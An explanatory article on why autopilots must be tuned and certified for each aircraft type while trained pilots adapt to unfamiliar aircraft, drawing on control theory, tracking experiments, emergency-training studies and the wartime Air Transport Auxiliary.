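# Why pilots adapt to unfamiliar aircraft and autopilots do not

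## What an autopilot is tuned to, and what changes with the aircraft

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold or reach a commanded attitude (the angles of the nose and wings relative to the horizon), heading, height, speed or path. Wang's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* traces autopilots from Lawrence Sperry's gyroscopic stabiliser of 1912, which held heading and height, to current systems that follow three-dimensional paths and land the aircraft.

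An autopilot usually works only on the aircraft its engineers designed it for. On a different design, it will often fly badly or not work at all until someone re-engineers it. Trained pilots can often fly a kind of aircraft they have never seen before, and a few have had to do so in an emergency. The contrast is not absolute, since pilots carry wrong habits from one aircraft to the next and some recent controllers adjust themselves in flight.

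An aircraft type is a design that a regulator has certified as one model or family, such as the Airbus A320. To certify a design, the regulator approves it after evidence that it meets safety requirements. A type rating is the qualification a pilot needs to fly a particular large or jet aircraft type. Transfer is the effect that skill or software developed on one aircraft has on performance in another. Transfer can improve performance, but negative transfer makes it worse than it would have been without the earlier learning.

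### Feedback, gain and loops

Autopilots work by feedback. A sensor measures what the aircraft is doing, a computer (in Sperry's day, a mechanism) compares the measurement with the command, and an actuator, usually an electric or hydraulic motor, moves a control surface to reduce the difference. This cycle repeats continuously while the autopilot is on. Flight Safety Australia's *Make George your friend* recounts how Sperry demonstrated the principle in Paris in 1914. He flew past a grandstand with his hands in the air while his assistant, Emil Cachin, climbed out onto the wing, and the aircraft stayed level. The gyroscope registered only the tilt, not its cause, and the controls moved to correct it.

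An autopilot's gain sets how far it moves the control surfaces in response to a given error. At a gain of 0.5, for example, a 10° error in roll angle makes the autopilot deflect the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, by 5°. The avionics maker Garmin lets the installer of one of its small-aircraft autopilots set the gain of the pitch servo, the motor that moves the elevator, from 0.00 to 10.00 in steps of 0.05. Garmin advises setting it high enough for the autopilot to fly the desired pitch, vertical speed and height properly, but low enough to keep the elevator from moving too aggressively.

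The right gain depends on the airframe, and people commonly find it by trial. *Roll, Pitch and Yaw Controller Tuning* describes the procedure for ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software for drones and model aircraft. The operator raises the gain in increments of 0.01, demanding a sudden change of angle after each one. When the aircraft starts to overshoot or oscillate, the operator cuts the gain by 25 to 50 per cent. The operator also raises a second setting, which responds to how fast the angle is changing, in steps of 0.001 until it too causes oscillation, and then halves it. Makers of equipment for crewed aircraft publish similar guides. The 2024 revision of Dynon's *SkyView Autopilot In Flight Tuning Guide* added advice on curing roll oscillations.

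Most autopilots nest one feedback loop inside another. The fast inner loop holds the aircraft's attitude by adjusting control surfaces or motors. The slower outer loop controls heading, height, speed or route by sending commands to the inner loop. If a pilot selects a new heading, the outer loop converts it into a bank angle, such as 20°, and the inner loop moves the ailerons until the aircraft reaches that angle.

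The outer loop is much easier to move between aircraft than the inner loop, because part of its job is geometry. In a steady level turn, the rate of turn is g·tan(φ)/V, where g is the acceleration of gravity, φ the bank angle and V the speed. At 20° of bank and 100 knots, a trainer turns at about 4° per second, and so would an airliner if it could fly that slowly. The size of the ailerons doesn't affect this formula, but it does affect how the inner loop must be tuned.

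### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and the model leaves out a great deal. Let the roll angle φ obey

φ'' = −aφ' + Lδ

where φ' is the roll rate, φ'' the roll acceleration and δ the aileron deflection. The constant a measures how strongly the air damps a roll, and L how much roll acceleration each unit of aileron produces. The autopilot commands an aileron deflection of K(φc − φ), where φc is the commanded roll angle and K the gain. The actuator needs time to get there: it closes about 63 per cent of any gap in 0.1 seconds.

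That lag is where the trouble starts. While the ailerons catch up with the command, the aircraft keeps rolling, so each correction arrives slightly late, and a strong correction that arrives late pushes the aircraft past its target. Combining the three relations gives an equation whose roots show whether a disturbance dies away or grows:

0.1s³ + (1 + 0.1a)s² + as + KL = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard stability test, guarantees that every disturbance dies away if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. With a = 2, this means KL must stay below a(1 + 0.1a)/0.1, which is 24. The gain K and the aileron strength L affect the result only through their product, so whether a given K is safe depends on L.

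Now take two aircraft that differ only in L: a gentle one with L = 4 and a lively one with L = 60.

| Gain K | Aircraft | KL | What happens after a commanded roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gentle | 2 | Overshoots by about 8 per cent and settles in a few seconds |
| 0.5 | Lively | 30 | Oscillates every 1.3 seconds, the swings doubling in about 4 seconds |
| 1/30 | Lively | 2 | Same good behaviour as the gentle aircraft at 0.5 |
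| 1/30 | Gentle | 0.13 | Takes about 14 seconds to cover the first 63 per cent of the change |

An autopilot tuned on the gentle aircraft and installed unchanged in the lively one would lose control of the roll within seconds. Retuning it for the lively aircraft fixes this but makes it nearly useless on the gentle one in a gust or a turn. The actuator also matters, because doubling its lag to 0.2 seconds lowers the upper limit on KL from 24 to 14 in the same aircraft.

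### Two real aircraft

Measured and estimated values of a and L exist for many aircraft. *Aircraft Stability and Control Data* (Teper, 1969) lists them for ten, including the Navion, a light single-engined aeroplane, and the Douglas DC-8, a four-engined airliner. Teper warned that some of the figures might be early design estimates, so they are better for comparing aircraft than for building an autopilot. The last two rows below are calculated from the damping and aileron rows by division.

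| | Navion, level flight at 104 knots | DC-8, approach at 144 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2,750 lb | 190,000 lb |
| Roll damping, a | 8.4 per second | 0.95 per second |
| Aileron effectiveness, L | 29.0 per second² | 0.73 per second² |
| Time to reach 63% of the final roll rate | 0.12 s | 1.05 s |
| Final roll rate per degree of aileron | 3.5° per second | 0.76° per second |

By this measure, the Navion's ailerons are forty times as effective as the DC-8's, a wider gap than the fifteenfold one in the invented example. Both aircraft are still stable in the simple model with K = 1 and the 0.1-second actuator, because the Navion's damping is also about nine times as great, and more damping allows a higher gain before an aircraft becomes unstable. Each overshoots by roughly 15 per cent, but the Navion reaches the top of its first swing in about 0.8 seconds and the DC-8 in about 4.3.

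The invented numbers therefore make the danger look more regular than it is, and a borrowed gain can turn out tolerable. But the fivefold difference in pace would also affect an outer loop designed for a one-second roll. The model also treats rolling as if it happened alone. In Teper's data, the DC-8 on approach has a lightly damped oscillation called Dutch roll, in which the nose swings and the wings rock together, with a period of a little over six seconds. The borrowed autopilot would be moving the ailerons at close to that pace, so an engineer would have to check that the two motions did not reinforce each other. In the Navion, the same oscillation takes less than three seconds and dies out faster.

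### Why one aircraft needs many gains

L changes even on a single aircraft, because the force on a deflected surface grows with dynamic pressure, which rises with air density and the square of speed. In Teper's sea-level figures for the A-7A, a naval attack jet, aileron effectiveness rises from 5.34 at Mach 0.25 to 28.4 at Mach 0.6. Speed increases by a factor of 2.4 over that range, so its square increases by 5.8, close to the 5.3 increase in aileron effectiveness. Roll damping slightly more than doubles.

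The rule fails at Mach 0.9. Aileron effectiveness should be near 70, but the tabulated figure is 25.2, slightly lower than at Mach 0.6, while the damping has more than doubled again. Engineers could not have set gains for this part of the A-7A's operating range by extrapolating from lower speeds. They had to test the aircraft, or a model of it in a wind tunnel.

Engineers handle such variation with gain scheduling. They prepare gains for many flight conditions in advance, and the autopilot selects among them using measured speed, height or configuration. *Gain scheduling for a passenger aircraft control system*, a 2010 Cranfield University thesis, describes the usual design, in which local controllers are spread over the flight envelope (the range of speeds and heights in which the aircraft may fly) and a scheduler interpolates between their gains. Teper's diagrams show earlier versions in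 the stability systems of military jets. The A-4D's system scheduled roll and yaw damping by indicated airspeed. The system in the B-58, a supersonic bomber, scheduled five gains by Mach number and another five by altitude.

An autopilot's gains also need a separate schedule for the flaps, which extend from the wing for take-off and landing and change both its lift and the aircraft's balance. *Control law synthesis for an airplane with relaxed static stability* describes an elevator controller for a transport whose tail was made so small, to save fuel, that the aircraft lacked satisfactory natural stability in pitch. The designers worked out the controller at one operating point, then made its gains vary with dynamic pressure and flap position.

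Gain schedules depend on good measurements, so designers have to provide for losing them. *Flight Control System Gain*, a set of notes on a fly-by-wire aircraft (one in which computers stand between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces), describes normal gains that fall as airspeed rises. Outside the normal mode, the aircraft has only two fixed gains. It uses the low gain, suited to 340 knots, when the flap and gear handles are both up, and the high gain, suited to 250 knots, when either is down. A pilot flying below 200 knots outside the normal mode can improve the response by extending some flap.

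A scheduled autopilot selects numbers that engineers chose beforehand for one aircraft type, and it keeps doing so even when the aircraft doesn't respond as they expected. This is not adaptation, because an adaptive controller changes its own behaviour in flight based on the response it observes. A schedule copied to another type still contains numbers chosen for the original aircraft, and making the schedule more detailed does not correct that.

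### Beyond the dynamics

Four things tie an autopilot to an aircraft type: the aircraft's dynamics, meaning how its motion responds to its controls, its speed and the air; the autopilot's sensors, actuators and data formats; its limits and mode logic; and its approval. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. For example, a controller that retuned itself perfectly to new dynamics would still fail if it received speed in the wrong units.

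The elevator controller for the small-tailed transport takes in six measurements: the force on the control column, vertical and forward acceleration, pitch rate, airspeed and vertical speed. An aircraft without a column-force sensor cannot use it unmodified. Sign conventions matter as much as hardware. Teper's tables give aileron effectiveness a minus sign for the DC-8 and a plus sign for the Navion because the two sets of data count opposite deflections as positive, although the ailerons roll both aircraft in the ordinary way. In an autopilot, a reversed sign makes every correction push the aircraft away from the target.

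The actuators also have settings. The installer of Garmin's pitch servo must set a maximum torque, from 15 to 100 per cent, as well as the gain. The torque must be high enough that the servo's clutch does not slip under air loads, but low enough that the pilot can overpower it. Autopilots also differ in how they handle trim, the adjustment that holds a control surface in place so that the pilot need not keep pushing. Some run the trim motors, and others leave trim to the pilot. In 2015 a student flying alone in a Cessna 172S died near Ballarat, Australia. Flight Safety Australia reports that investigators concluded the student had probably moved the controls with the autopilot engaged, unaware that it would trim against those movements. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was trimmed steeply nose-down.

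A software fault can also depend on a particular piece of hardware. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered owners to update the software of Garmin's GFC 500, an autopilot for light aircraft, after a report that the trim ran away when a pilot first engaged the autopilot. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Various Airplanes* (2024), the software mishandled certain failures of the main pitch servo, and the order covered aircraft that also had an optional trim servo. The repair took about an hour, but the order affected an estimated 5,900 aircraft on the US register, across many models that shared the software and therefore its fault.

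Limits and mode logic are rules rather than tuning. A mode is what the autopilot is currently holding or following, such as a height or a radio beam, and mode logic determines when each mode may engage, switch or disengage. Garmin's *GFC 500 Autopilot with ESP* (2023) sets out the rules for the Cirrus SR20, a light aircraft. The pilot may engage the autopilot only between 70 and 190 knots, must switch it off below 200 feet on an approach and below 800 feet otherwise, and must not let the fuel in the two wings differ by more than 15 gallons. If the autopilot loses a navigation signal it is tracking, it levels the wings and reverts to a basic roll mode.

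Autopilot restrictions vary between aircraft. Cessna's *Section 9*, a supplement to the 172S handbook, limits autopilot use to speeds between 70 and 140 knots and to no more than 10° of flap. Older versions of the twin-engined Piper PA-31 have flaps with no protection against one side extending without the other. Pilots of aircraft with such flaps often have to disconnect the autopilot before moving them, because it could hide the resulting roll until too late. This restriction exists because of a weakness in the flap system, not because of the autopilot's gain, and nobody could deduce it from watching how the aircraft rolls.

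For large aircraft, the control rules themselves vary with the aircraft's flight condition and configuration. *Development of Control Laws for the Simulation of a New Transport Aircraft* describes protection limits that vary with altitude, Mach number, mass, flaps and landing gear. For small aircraft, Garmin's *G3X/G3X Touch Installation Manual* includes instructions for the installer to enter minimum and maximum airspeeds by hand.

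### What an approval covers

The GFC 500 can fly many types of aircraft, but the legal requirements differ between them. Installing it in an existing design requires a supplemental type certificate, the FAA's approval of a modification. The SR20's owner must also add a supplement written for that aircraft to its handbook. The supplement names the acceptable software versions and records that the original Cirrus trim mechanism stays in place, driven through a Garmin servo. Owners of Cessna 182s get a different supplement, Garmin's *GFC 500 Autopilot in Textron 182 Series*, which lists eighteen variants by letter. Approval can also depend on how an aircraft has been modified. AVweb's *Garmin Adds Two New Piston Aircraft Lines To Its GFC 500 Market* reported approval for certain Cessna 206s fitted with a kit for short take-offs and landings, and for the Piper Twin Comanche. The approved list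 then stood at 26 lines of aircraft.

An older flight computer, the KC-192, shows how little of an autopilot may need to change between aircraft. It is certified in 40 aircraft types, according to the *Avionics FAQ* from Southeast Aerospace, an equipment distributor. The computer is the same in each type, and two small plug-in modules hold the algorithms for the particular airframe. The maker seals these modules in resin so that nobody can alter them. Someone still had to work out what to put in the modules for each type.

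Approval differs from the other three ties because its absence is not evidence that the autopilot would fail. An autopilot without a certificate for some aircraft might fly it well, and closely related aircraft can often share the same gains. When people say that autopilots do not work on other types, they sometimes mean a physical limit and sometimes a missing certificate. The same confusion can lead people to overrate or underrate a pilot, because a type rating determines whether a captain may legally fly a given airliner, but a captain without one may or may not be able to fly it.

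A pilot who changes aircraft also meets all four differences: the new aircraft responds differently to the controls, has different instruments and levers, has different limits, and requires a different qualification. The handbook can supply the limits and an examiner the qualification, but pilots have to adjust to the control response themselves. They have something like a gain, which is how far they move the stick for a given error, and nobody sets it for them before take-off. If the aircraft rolls too briskly, the pilot can move the stick less. Experiments can measure how quickly pilots make that correction and how often they get it wrong.

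## Experiments on how pilots adjust to unfamiliar controls and events

Besides changing their gain, pilots can change the kind of correction they make, for instance by responding to how fast an error is growing as well as to its size. Before the Second World War, British researchers judged that this flexibility made piloted flight almost impossible to analyse mathematically, because the same pilot would follow different laws in different machines. During the war, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin partly solved this problem by measuring how men aimed a power-driven gun.

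McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965) took such measurements much further for the US Air Force in *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*. They called the pilot "enormously adaptive" and said this was why pilots were so hard to describe mathematically. Their experiments varied the simulated vehicle and the target the pilot had to follow, and recorded how the pilot's behaviour changed.

### Tracking an error on a screen

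In a compensatory tracking task, the screen shows only an error, the gap between where the vehicle should be and where it is. The participant moves a small side stick to keep the gap at zero. The target's motion is the sum of ten sine waves, which looks too random for anyone to learn. A computer simulates how the aircraft responds to the stick. Engineers call this simulated aircraft the controlled element.

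The participants in these experiments were mostly pilots, with some people well practised in simulators. They trained until their scores levelled off, and they gave their full attention to controlling one axis, with no other tasks. The figures therefore describe people performing near their best.

The experimenters know which frequencies make up the target, so for each one they can calculate how large the stick movement is compared with the error and how far it lags behind. Those two quantities, across all the frequencies, describe the pilot in the same terms that engineers use for an autopilot. Engineers treat the stick movement that does not follow from the target as noise that the pilot adds.

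Three controlled elements became standard. In the notation below, the constant K sets the strength of the response, and each division by s stands for one accumulation over time.

| Controlled element | What a held stick deflection produces | Rough equivalent in flight | What the pilot supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | A fixed angle | A computer turns stick position into an attitude | Lag: the stick follows the accumulated error |
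| K/s | A steady rate | A computer turns stick position into a rate of pitch or roll | Plain gain: the stick follows the error itself |
| K/s² | A steady acceleration | A spacecraft turning with its damping system off | Lead: the stick follows how fast the error is changing |

The difference is visible in the raw recordings. When an instructor pilot controlled K/s, the stick trace looked like a scaled copy of the error, shifted by 0.14 seconds. With K/s², the traces matched only when the experimenters added up the stick movements over time and shifted the error by 0.43 seconds, so the pilot was responding to the error's rate of change. With the plain K element, a different, less practised participant moved the stick in proportion to the accumulated error, with a delay of 0.18 seconds.

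### The crossover model

Multiplying what the pilot supplies by the controlled element gives the same form in all three cases, a constant divided by s. The crossover model states this as

Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) ≈ ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here Yp describes the pilot, Yc the controlled element, and ω the frequency of the error in radians per second (6.3 radians per second is one cycle per second). The symbol j is the square root of −1, used to represent timing. Together, the pilot and element amplify an error by ωc/ω, where ωc is the crossover frequency, at which the amplification is one. They therefore correct errors slower than ωc strongly and faster ones weakly. The delay τ is the time the pilot takes to see the error, process it and move the muscles.

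An autopilot with fixed gains keeps Yp constant, so the product of Yp and the aircraft's dynamics changes whenever the aircraft does, while pilots change Yp and keep that product roughly constant. This involves more than raising or lowering a gain, because pilots switch between lag, plain gain and lead, which are different forms of control.

A fixed controller needs the right form for the element it controls. A plain gain suits K/s, but on K/s² it pushes towards the target for as long as any error remains, so the vehicle is moving fastest as it passes the target. The same then happens from the other side. With any delay, the swings grow whatever the gain. Retuning, as described for ArduPilot's single roll gain, could not fix this, because the controller needs a term that responds to the rate of change. Autopilots usually have one for this reason.

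For a target with movements up to 2.5 radians per second, the average crossover frequency ωc was 4.75 radians per second with K/s and 3.25 with K/s². The delays τ were 0.18 and 0.33 seconds. The model predicts stability as long as ωc multiplied by τ stays below π/2, about 1.57. Pilots worked at 54 per cent of this limit with K/s and 68 per cent with K/s², so they had less stability margin on the harder element even though they responded more slowly.

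By a rule derived from the model, if the target contains frequencies up to ωi and the crossover frequency is ωc, the typical error is about ωi/(1.73ωc) of the target's typical movement. For a gentle target with ωi = 1 radian per second, the predicted error is 12 per cent with K/s and 18 per cent with K/s². Practice raises the crossover frequency and shortens the delay, until both level off.

The model holds only near crossover. At much lower frequencies, where errors change slowly and performance hardly depends on exactly how the pilot responds, pilots show consistent personal styles that the model does not capture. The display also matters. In *Human Pilot Dynamic Response in Single-Loop Systems with Compensatory and Pursuit Displays*, Wasicko, McRuer and Magdaleno (1966) compared the error-only (compensatory) display with a pursuit display, which shows the target and the vehicle separately,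 much as a pilot sees the runway through the windscreen. They studied one participant, after checking that his results with the compensatory display resembled those of a larger group of pilots. Earlier comparisons had found that people usually track better with a pursuit display, though not always. They also cite a theory that pilots rely on the extra information as they become skilled and return to reacting to the error under stress.

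### From the Navion to the DC-8

The roll equation used earlier for the Navion and the DC-8 falls between two of the standard elements, K/s and K/s². The roll angle responds to aileron as L/(s(s + a)), where L is the aileron effectiveness and a is the roll damping. This behaves like K/s at frequencies well below a and like K/s² at frequencies well above it. Teper's figures for a are 8.4 per second for the Navion and 0.95 for the DC-8 on approach. Pilots in the tracking experiments worked at 3 to 5 radians per second, where the Navion resembles K/s and the DC-8 resembles K/s².

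At 3 radians per second, the Navion's roll angle lags the ailerons by about 110° and the DC-8's by about 162°. A pilot's delay of 0.18 seconds adds another 31°. The control loop becomes unstable if the total lag reaches 180° at the crossover frequency. The total is 141° for the Navion, which leaves a comfortable margin, and 193° for the DC-8. A pilot who only used more aileron in the DC-8, to correct roll as quickly as in the Navion, would make it roll back and forth in growing swings. Without lead, the pilot would have to keep the crossover frequency below about 2.2 radians per second and accept slower corrections.

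A pilot supplies lead by taking off some aileron before the wings reach the chosen angle. The instructor pilot did this when given an element with a damping of 3 per second. The pilot's stick movements contained almost exactly the lead needed to cancel the element's sluggishness, with a delay of 0.16 seconds. In the DC-8, the pilot would also need roughly fourteen times as much aileron for the same error at 3 radians per second, although the linkage between wheel and aileron can provide part of that.

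These calculations leave out the DC-8's Dutch roll, its engines and its checklists. They explain only why someone who has learned to control one aircraft by hand already knows how to make the kinds of correction that another will need.

### Where people lose control

Delay sets a hard limit on how unstable a system a person can control. In an unstable element, K/(s − λ), an uncorrected error doubles every 0.69/λ seconds. A controller that responds only in proportion to the error, after a delay of τ seconds, can stabilize the element only if λτ is below 1. Pilots managed well at λ = 2, when the error doubles every 0.35 seconds, and their delay shortened to 0.13 seconds. At that delay, the theoretical limit on λ is about 7.7, a doubling every 0.09 seconds. A person would fail at a lower λ because the limit leaves no margin for noise.

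Experimenters turned this failure into a test. They gradually raise λ until the participant loses control, and the value of λ at that point measures the participant's delay. Researchers have used the test to study the effects of heat, noise, alcohol, amphetamine, fatigue and enforced bed rest.

People also fail when an element requires too much lead. With three accumulations, K/s³, the pilot would have to respond to the acceleration of the error, which adds more than half a second to the delay. Crossover would then have to stay below about 2.3 radians per second, even with no margin. Few aircraft are that sluggish in attitude, but holding a path or a height by hand involves more accumulations than holding an angle. Pilots handle this by controlling attitude first, nesting the tasks in the same way as an autopilot's inner and outer loops.

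Generating lead also takes concentration, and engineers who model pilots expect it to reduce a pilot's capacity to cope with the unexpected. A pilot can therefore keep an awkward aircraft steady on the screen but have little attention left to work out what is wrong with it.

### When the controls change in flight

In most of this work, the controlled element stayed the same throughout each run, but in flight it can change when a damping system fails or the load shifts. *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (van Ham, Pool and Mulder, 2022) reports that researchers in the 1960s divided a person's response to such a change into detecting it, identifying the new dynamics and modifying their own control. People generally completed all three in 2 to 5 seconds, depending on the change.

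Newer experiments at Delft University of Technology have measured detection directly. In *Online Identification and Detection of Manual Control Adaptation with Recursive Time Series*, Plaetinck, Pool and colleagues (2025) gave eight participants a pitch-tracking task lasting about 82 seconds. Halfway through most runs, the controlled element changed from resembling K/s to resembling K/s². The damping constant fell from 6 to 0.2 per second, a factor of 30, and the strength of the response fell to a third of its initial value. By comparison, the damping constants of the Navion and the DC-8 differ by a factor of about 9. The change took either about 0.35 seconds or about 15 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they thought the dynamics had changed, without knowing in advance whether a run contained a change.

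Participants pressed a median of 5.2 seconds after the midpoint of a sudden change and 11.4 seconds after the midpoint of a gradual one. In the gradual runs, most presses came when the transition was at least 95 per cent complete. Participants correctly reported 88 per cent of the changes. They also reported a change in 15 of the 47 runs that had none, although six of those reports came from one participant who had not realised that pressing was optional. Twelve of the false alarms came with the sluggish element, which is so hard to control that a participant can easily mistake ordinary difficulty for a fault.

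All eight participants adjusted their stick movements as the crossover model predicts. After the transition, they responded more strongly to the error's rate of change, some more than twice as strongly. Their tracking still got worse because the new element was harder to control.

Pilots may adjust their stick movements before they report a change. In the gradual runs, one of the computer methods that Plaetinck and colleagues used to detect altered stick movements flagged a change a median of 4.4 seconds before the pilot pressed the button. This is weak evidence, because the method was right in fewer than half of the runs. An earlier experiment with gradually changing vehicles also suggests early adjustment. At each stage of the change, pilots performed about as well as they did with a fixed vehicle that had the same dynamics.

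Pilots seem to detect a change when they see an error too large for the old aircraft. Van Ham and colleagues tested six students over 16 runs each, all with a sudden change similar to the one above. They measured the standard deviation of each participant's error before the change, and found that detections followed errors, or rates of change of error, of two to six standard deviations. A threshold of 3.9 standard deviations matched the detections best, triggering too early in 9.4 per cent of runs and missing the detection in 11.5 per cent. If this is right, pilots have to fly badly for a moment before they notice that the aircraft has changed, and they need enough experience of the old aircraft to recognise that the error is abnormal.

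In both Delft experiments, participants had practised with the two elements beforehand and knew that a switch might come. They were switching between forms of control they already had, whereas someone who takes over a strange aircraft has to find the right form without that practice. *Human-Operator Identification with Time-Varying ARX Models* describes this ability as "barely understood", and Barragan (2023), who tested detection with fifteen participants and a pursuit display, began from the same gap in knowledge.

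*Adaptive Manual Control* proposes modeling the pilot as an adaptive controller that compares the vehicle's response with the response it expects, and changes its own settings to reduce the difference. Ten participants supplied the data by controlling a vehicle whose dynamics switched from one kind to another and back. If a model of this kind fits, a machine could copy human adaptation in a tracking task. *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach* argues that no current automatic controller can compete with people at adapting. Testing that claim requires data from a machine flying the same changes, because detection times and tracking errors from people alone don't provide a comparison.

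### Familiar emergencies without the usual warning

To cope with an unfamiliar aircraft, a pilot has to hold it steady, recognise what has happened and choose a response. Tracking experiments test only the first of these.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises a 2013 study by Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on emergencies that airline training covers repeatedly, such as an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as presented in training and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots handled the familiar versions well but responded less reliably when the same problems occurred without the usual cues.

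The pilots already knew both the aircraft and the remedy. In the standard drill they did not have to recognise the problem, because a pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail only has to carry out the response. A check flight made up of such drills can therefore mislead examiners about how the same pilot would handle an unexpected failure on an ordinary day.

The two abilities also seem to fade differently. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) reports that pilots who rely on automation keep their instrument scanning and aircraft control skills reasonably well. Its findings suggest that whether they keep the thinking skills needed for manual flying may depend on how actively they follow what the automation is doing. A pilot could therefore retain all the control skills that the crossover model describes and still be slow to work out which instrument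 is wrong.

### Training for a problem nobody has practised

In a study published in 2018, researchers in the Netherlands tested a possible remedy. They divided twenty airline pilots, who averaged about 8,400 flying hours, into two groups of ten. Both groups flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propellers that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised fourteen short runs over about half an hour, ten with an engine failure and four with a rudder failure.

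The control group flew the runs in blocks, each with one kind of failure, and knew what would go wrong. For the other group, the experimenters mixed the failures and varied details such as the side, the timing and the wind. These pilots knew only that something would fail. After the first run of each pair, the experimenters explained the fault and how to respond. The group with mixed failures took longer to identify the faults during practice.

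The main test, at a different airport, combined the practised faults in a new way, and nobody had practised landing in that condition. During take-off the right engine slowly fell to 40 per cent power. Later, as the pilot turned parallel to the runway, the rudder lost 80 per cent of its effect. The left engine was now turning and rolling the aircraft, and below about 80 knots the control surfaces could not counter strong thrust from that engine. The pilot had to reduce power on the left engine, land fast, or descend steeply with little power.

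| Result in the main test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last stage flown with helpful differential throttle | 46% | 18% |

The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a gap in successful landings at least this large in only about 0.2 per cent of such experiments. Three pilots in the control group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, a habit that helps in many low-speed emergencies but made this one worse. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they named the faults, though several pilots never named them. The pilots with varied practice used the throttle better, and they also rated the events as easier to understand.

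Every pilot flew a crosswind landing with a fixed rudder before and after the practice. Both groups made fewer corrections the second time, and neither improved more than the other, so skill at handling the controls does not explain the result. The varied group seems to have learned how speed, thrust and control forces depend on one another, and that knowledge applies to a landing no one had rehearsed. Engineers who train controllers on many simulated vehicles hope for a similar effect.

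The experiment changed the variety of the practice and the lack of warning together, so it cannot separate their effects. It took place in a single session, and nobody retested the pilots months later.

Half an hour of varied practice with uneven thrust helped pilots with a new problem involving uneven thrust, but made no measurable difference to recognising a faulty instrument. Between the practice and the main test, the pilots flew a take-off in which the airspeed indicator began to read too low, with the error growing by one knot each second. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the control group 136, a difference well within chance. One pilot in the varied group never identified it and made an emergency landing.

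## Wartime ferry pilots who flew dozens of types

Pilots in Britain's Air Transport Auxiliary (ATA) had years of varied practice in real aircraft, compared with the Dutch pilots' half an hour in one simulated aircraft. The ATA was a civilian organisation that moved military aircraft between factories, maintenance units and squadrons from 1940 to 1945, which freed RAF and Royal Navy pilots for combat. According to the Maidenhead Heritage Centre's *Anything to Anywhere*, more than 1,250 men and women made 309,000 deliveries of 147 aircraft types, often flying a type they had never seen before.

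Most of the first recruits were experienced pilots too old or unfit for the RAF. Two of them, Charles Dutton and Stewart Keith-Jopp, each had only one arm but flew Spitfires and Typhoons. Others had done little flying. A biographical register of ATA pilots lists Elbert Anding with 4,980 hours before he joined and Irene Arckless with 53 hours solo. Later the ATA trained some of its pilots from scratch.

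Trevor Hunter, a New Zealander, flew 42 types in about 1,200 solo hours over four years. Hugh Bergel, who commanded one of the ATA's bases, flew about 950 aircraft of 80 types, according to the jacket of his later book, as reproduced in a listing from the American antiquarian booksellers' association (ABAA). The ATA Museum's *Stories & Diaries* puts his total at more than 105 types.

Despite these totals, much of the ATA's flying was in aircraft that its pilots already knew. Going by the jacket's figures, at most one in twelve of Bergel's deliveries was his first flight in a type. Lettice Curtis, one of the few women who flew four-engined bombers, flew 222 Halifaxes and 109 Stirlings.

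### Training by class

As the supply of qualified pilots ran out, the ATA asked A. R. O. MacMillan, chief flying instructor of the airline BOAC, to design a training course. MacMillan sorted aircraft into six classes by how they flew, the historian Helena Schrader writes in *ATA Training System* (2025). Once pilots had qualified on one aircraft in a class, they could deliver any other in that class without further instruction.

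| Class | Kind of aircraft | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light, one engine | Tiger Moth, Magister |
| 2 | Powerful, one engine | Hurricane, Spitfire, Mustang |
| 3 | Light, two engines | Oxford, Anson |
| 4 | Advanced, two engines | Blenheim, Wellington, Mosquito |
| 5 | Four engines | Halifax, Lancaster, Liberator |
| 6 | Flying boats | Catalina, Sunderland |

Pilots trained on the classes of aircraft in order. After each course they went to a ferry pool, one of the ATA's bases, and delivered aircraft of the new class, starting with easy trips. They returned for the next course when they were ready, with no deadline. The ATA did not let them specialise, so a pilot qualified on flying boats might still have to deliver a trainer.

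One wartime pilot recalled that the Class 2 course consisted of 13 hours on the Harvard, an American trainer, then five on the Hurricane and five on the Spitfire. Graduates could then fly Defiants, Mustangs and Typhoons. According to the jacket text of Bergel's book, instruction across all the classes covered about half a dozen representative types. The ATA's schools flew 133,247 hours and ran 6,013 conversion courses, so flights that looked improvised relied on a great deal of training.

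The rules were tighter for the heaviest aircraft. Class 5 pilots trained on the Halifax and could fly similar bombers, such as the Lancaster, only after gaining more experience and getting their commanding officer's permission. They also had a flight engineer or another crew member aboard. These rules were still looser than the modern type-rating system.

In MacMillan's class system, each promotion gave pilots only a few new things to manage, such as a second engine or a more powerful one, and they had time to get used to these before the next promotion. But aircraft in the same class, such as the Hurricane and the Typhoon, still differed a good deal, and the system relied on pilots to adapt to those differences.

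### What was on a card

Pilots carried the Ferry Pilots Notes, a ring-bound book of four-by-six-inch cards with details of each aircraft type. Schrader explains in *ATA Challenges: Aircraft* (2026) that the ATA also produced about thirty pages of Handling Notes on each aircraft, condensed from the makers' handbooks. The ATA's test pilots worked out the best cruising speeds, and the flap and engine settings for flying low and slowly. The writers left out weapons and aerobatics.

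A card condensed this further. It identified the engine and covered the fuel tanks, flaps and brakes. For each stage of the flight, it gave the speed, engine revolutions, boost (the pressure at which the supercharger feeds the engine), fuel mixture and propeller pitch, with the temperatures and oil pressure to watch. Some cards ended with a warning about a quirk of the type, but none explained how the aircraft worked.

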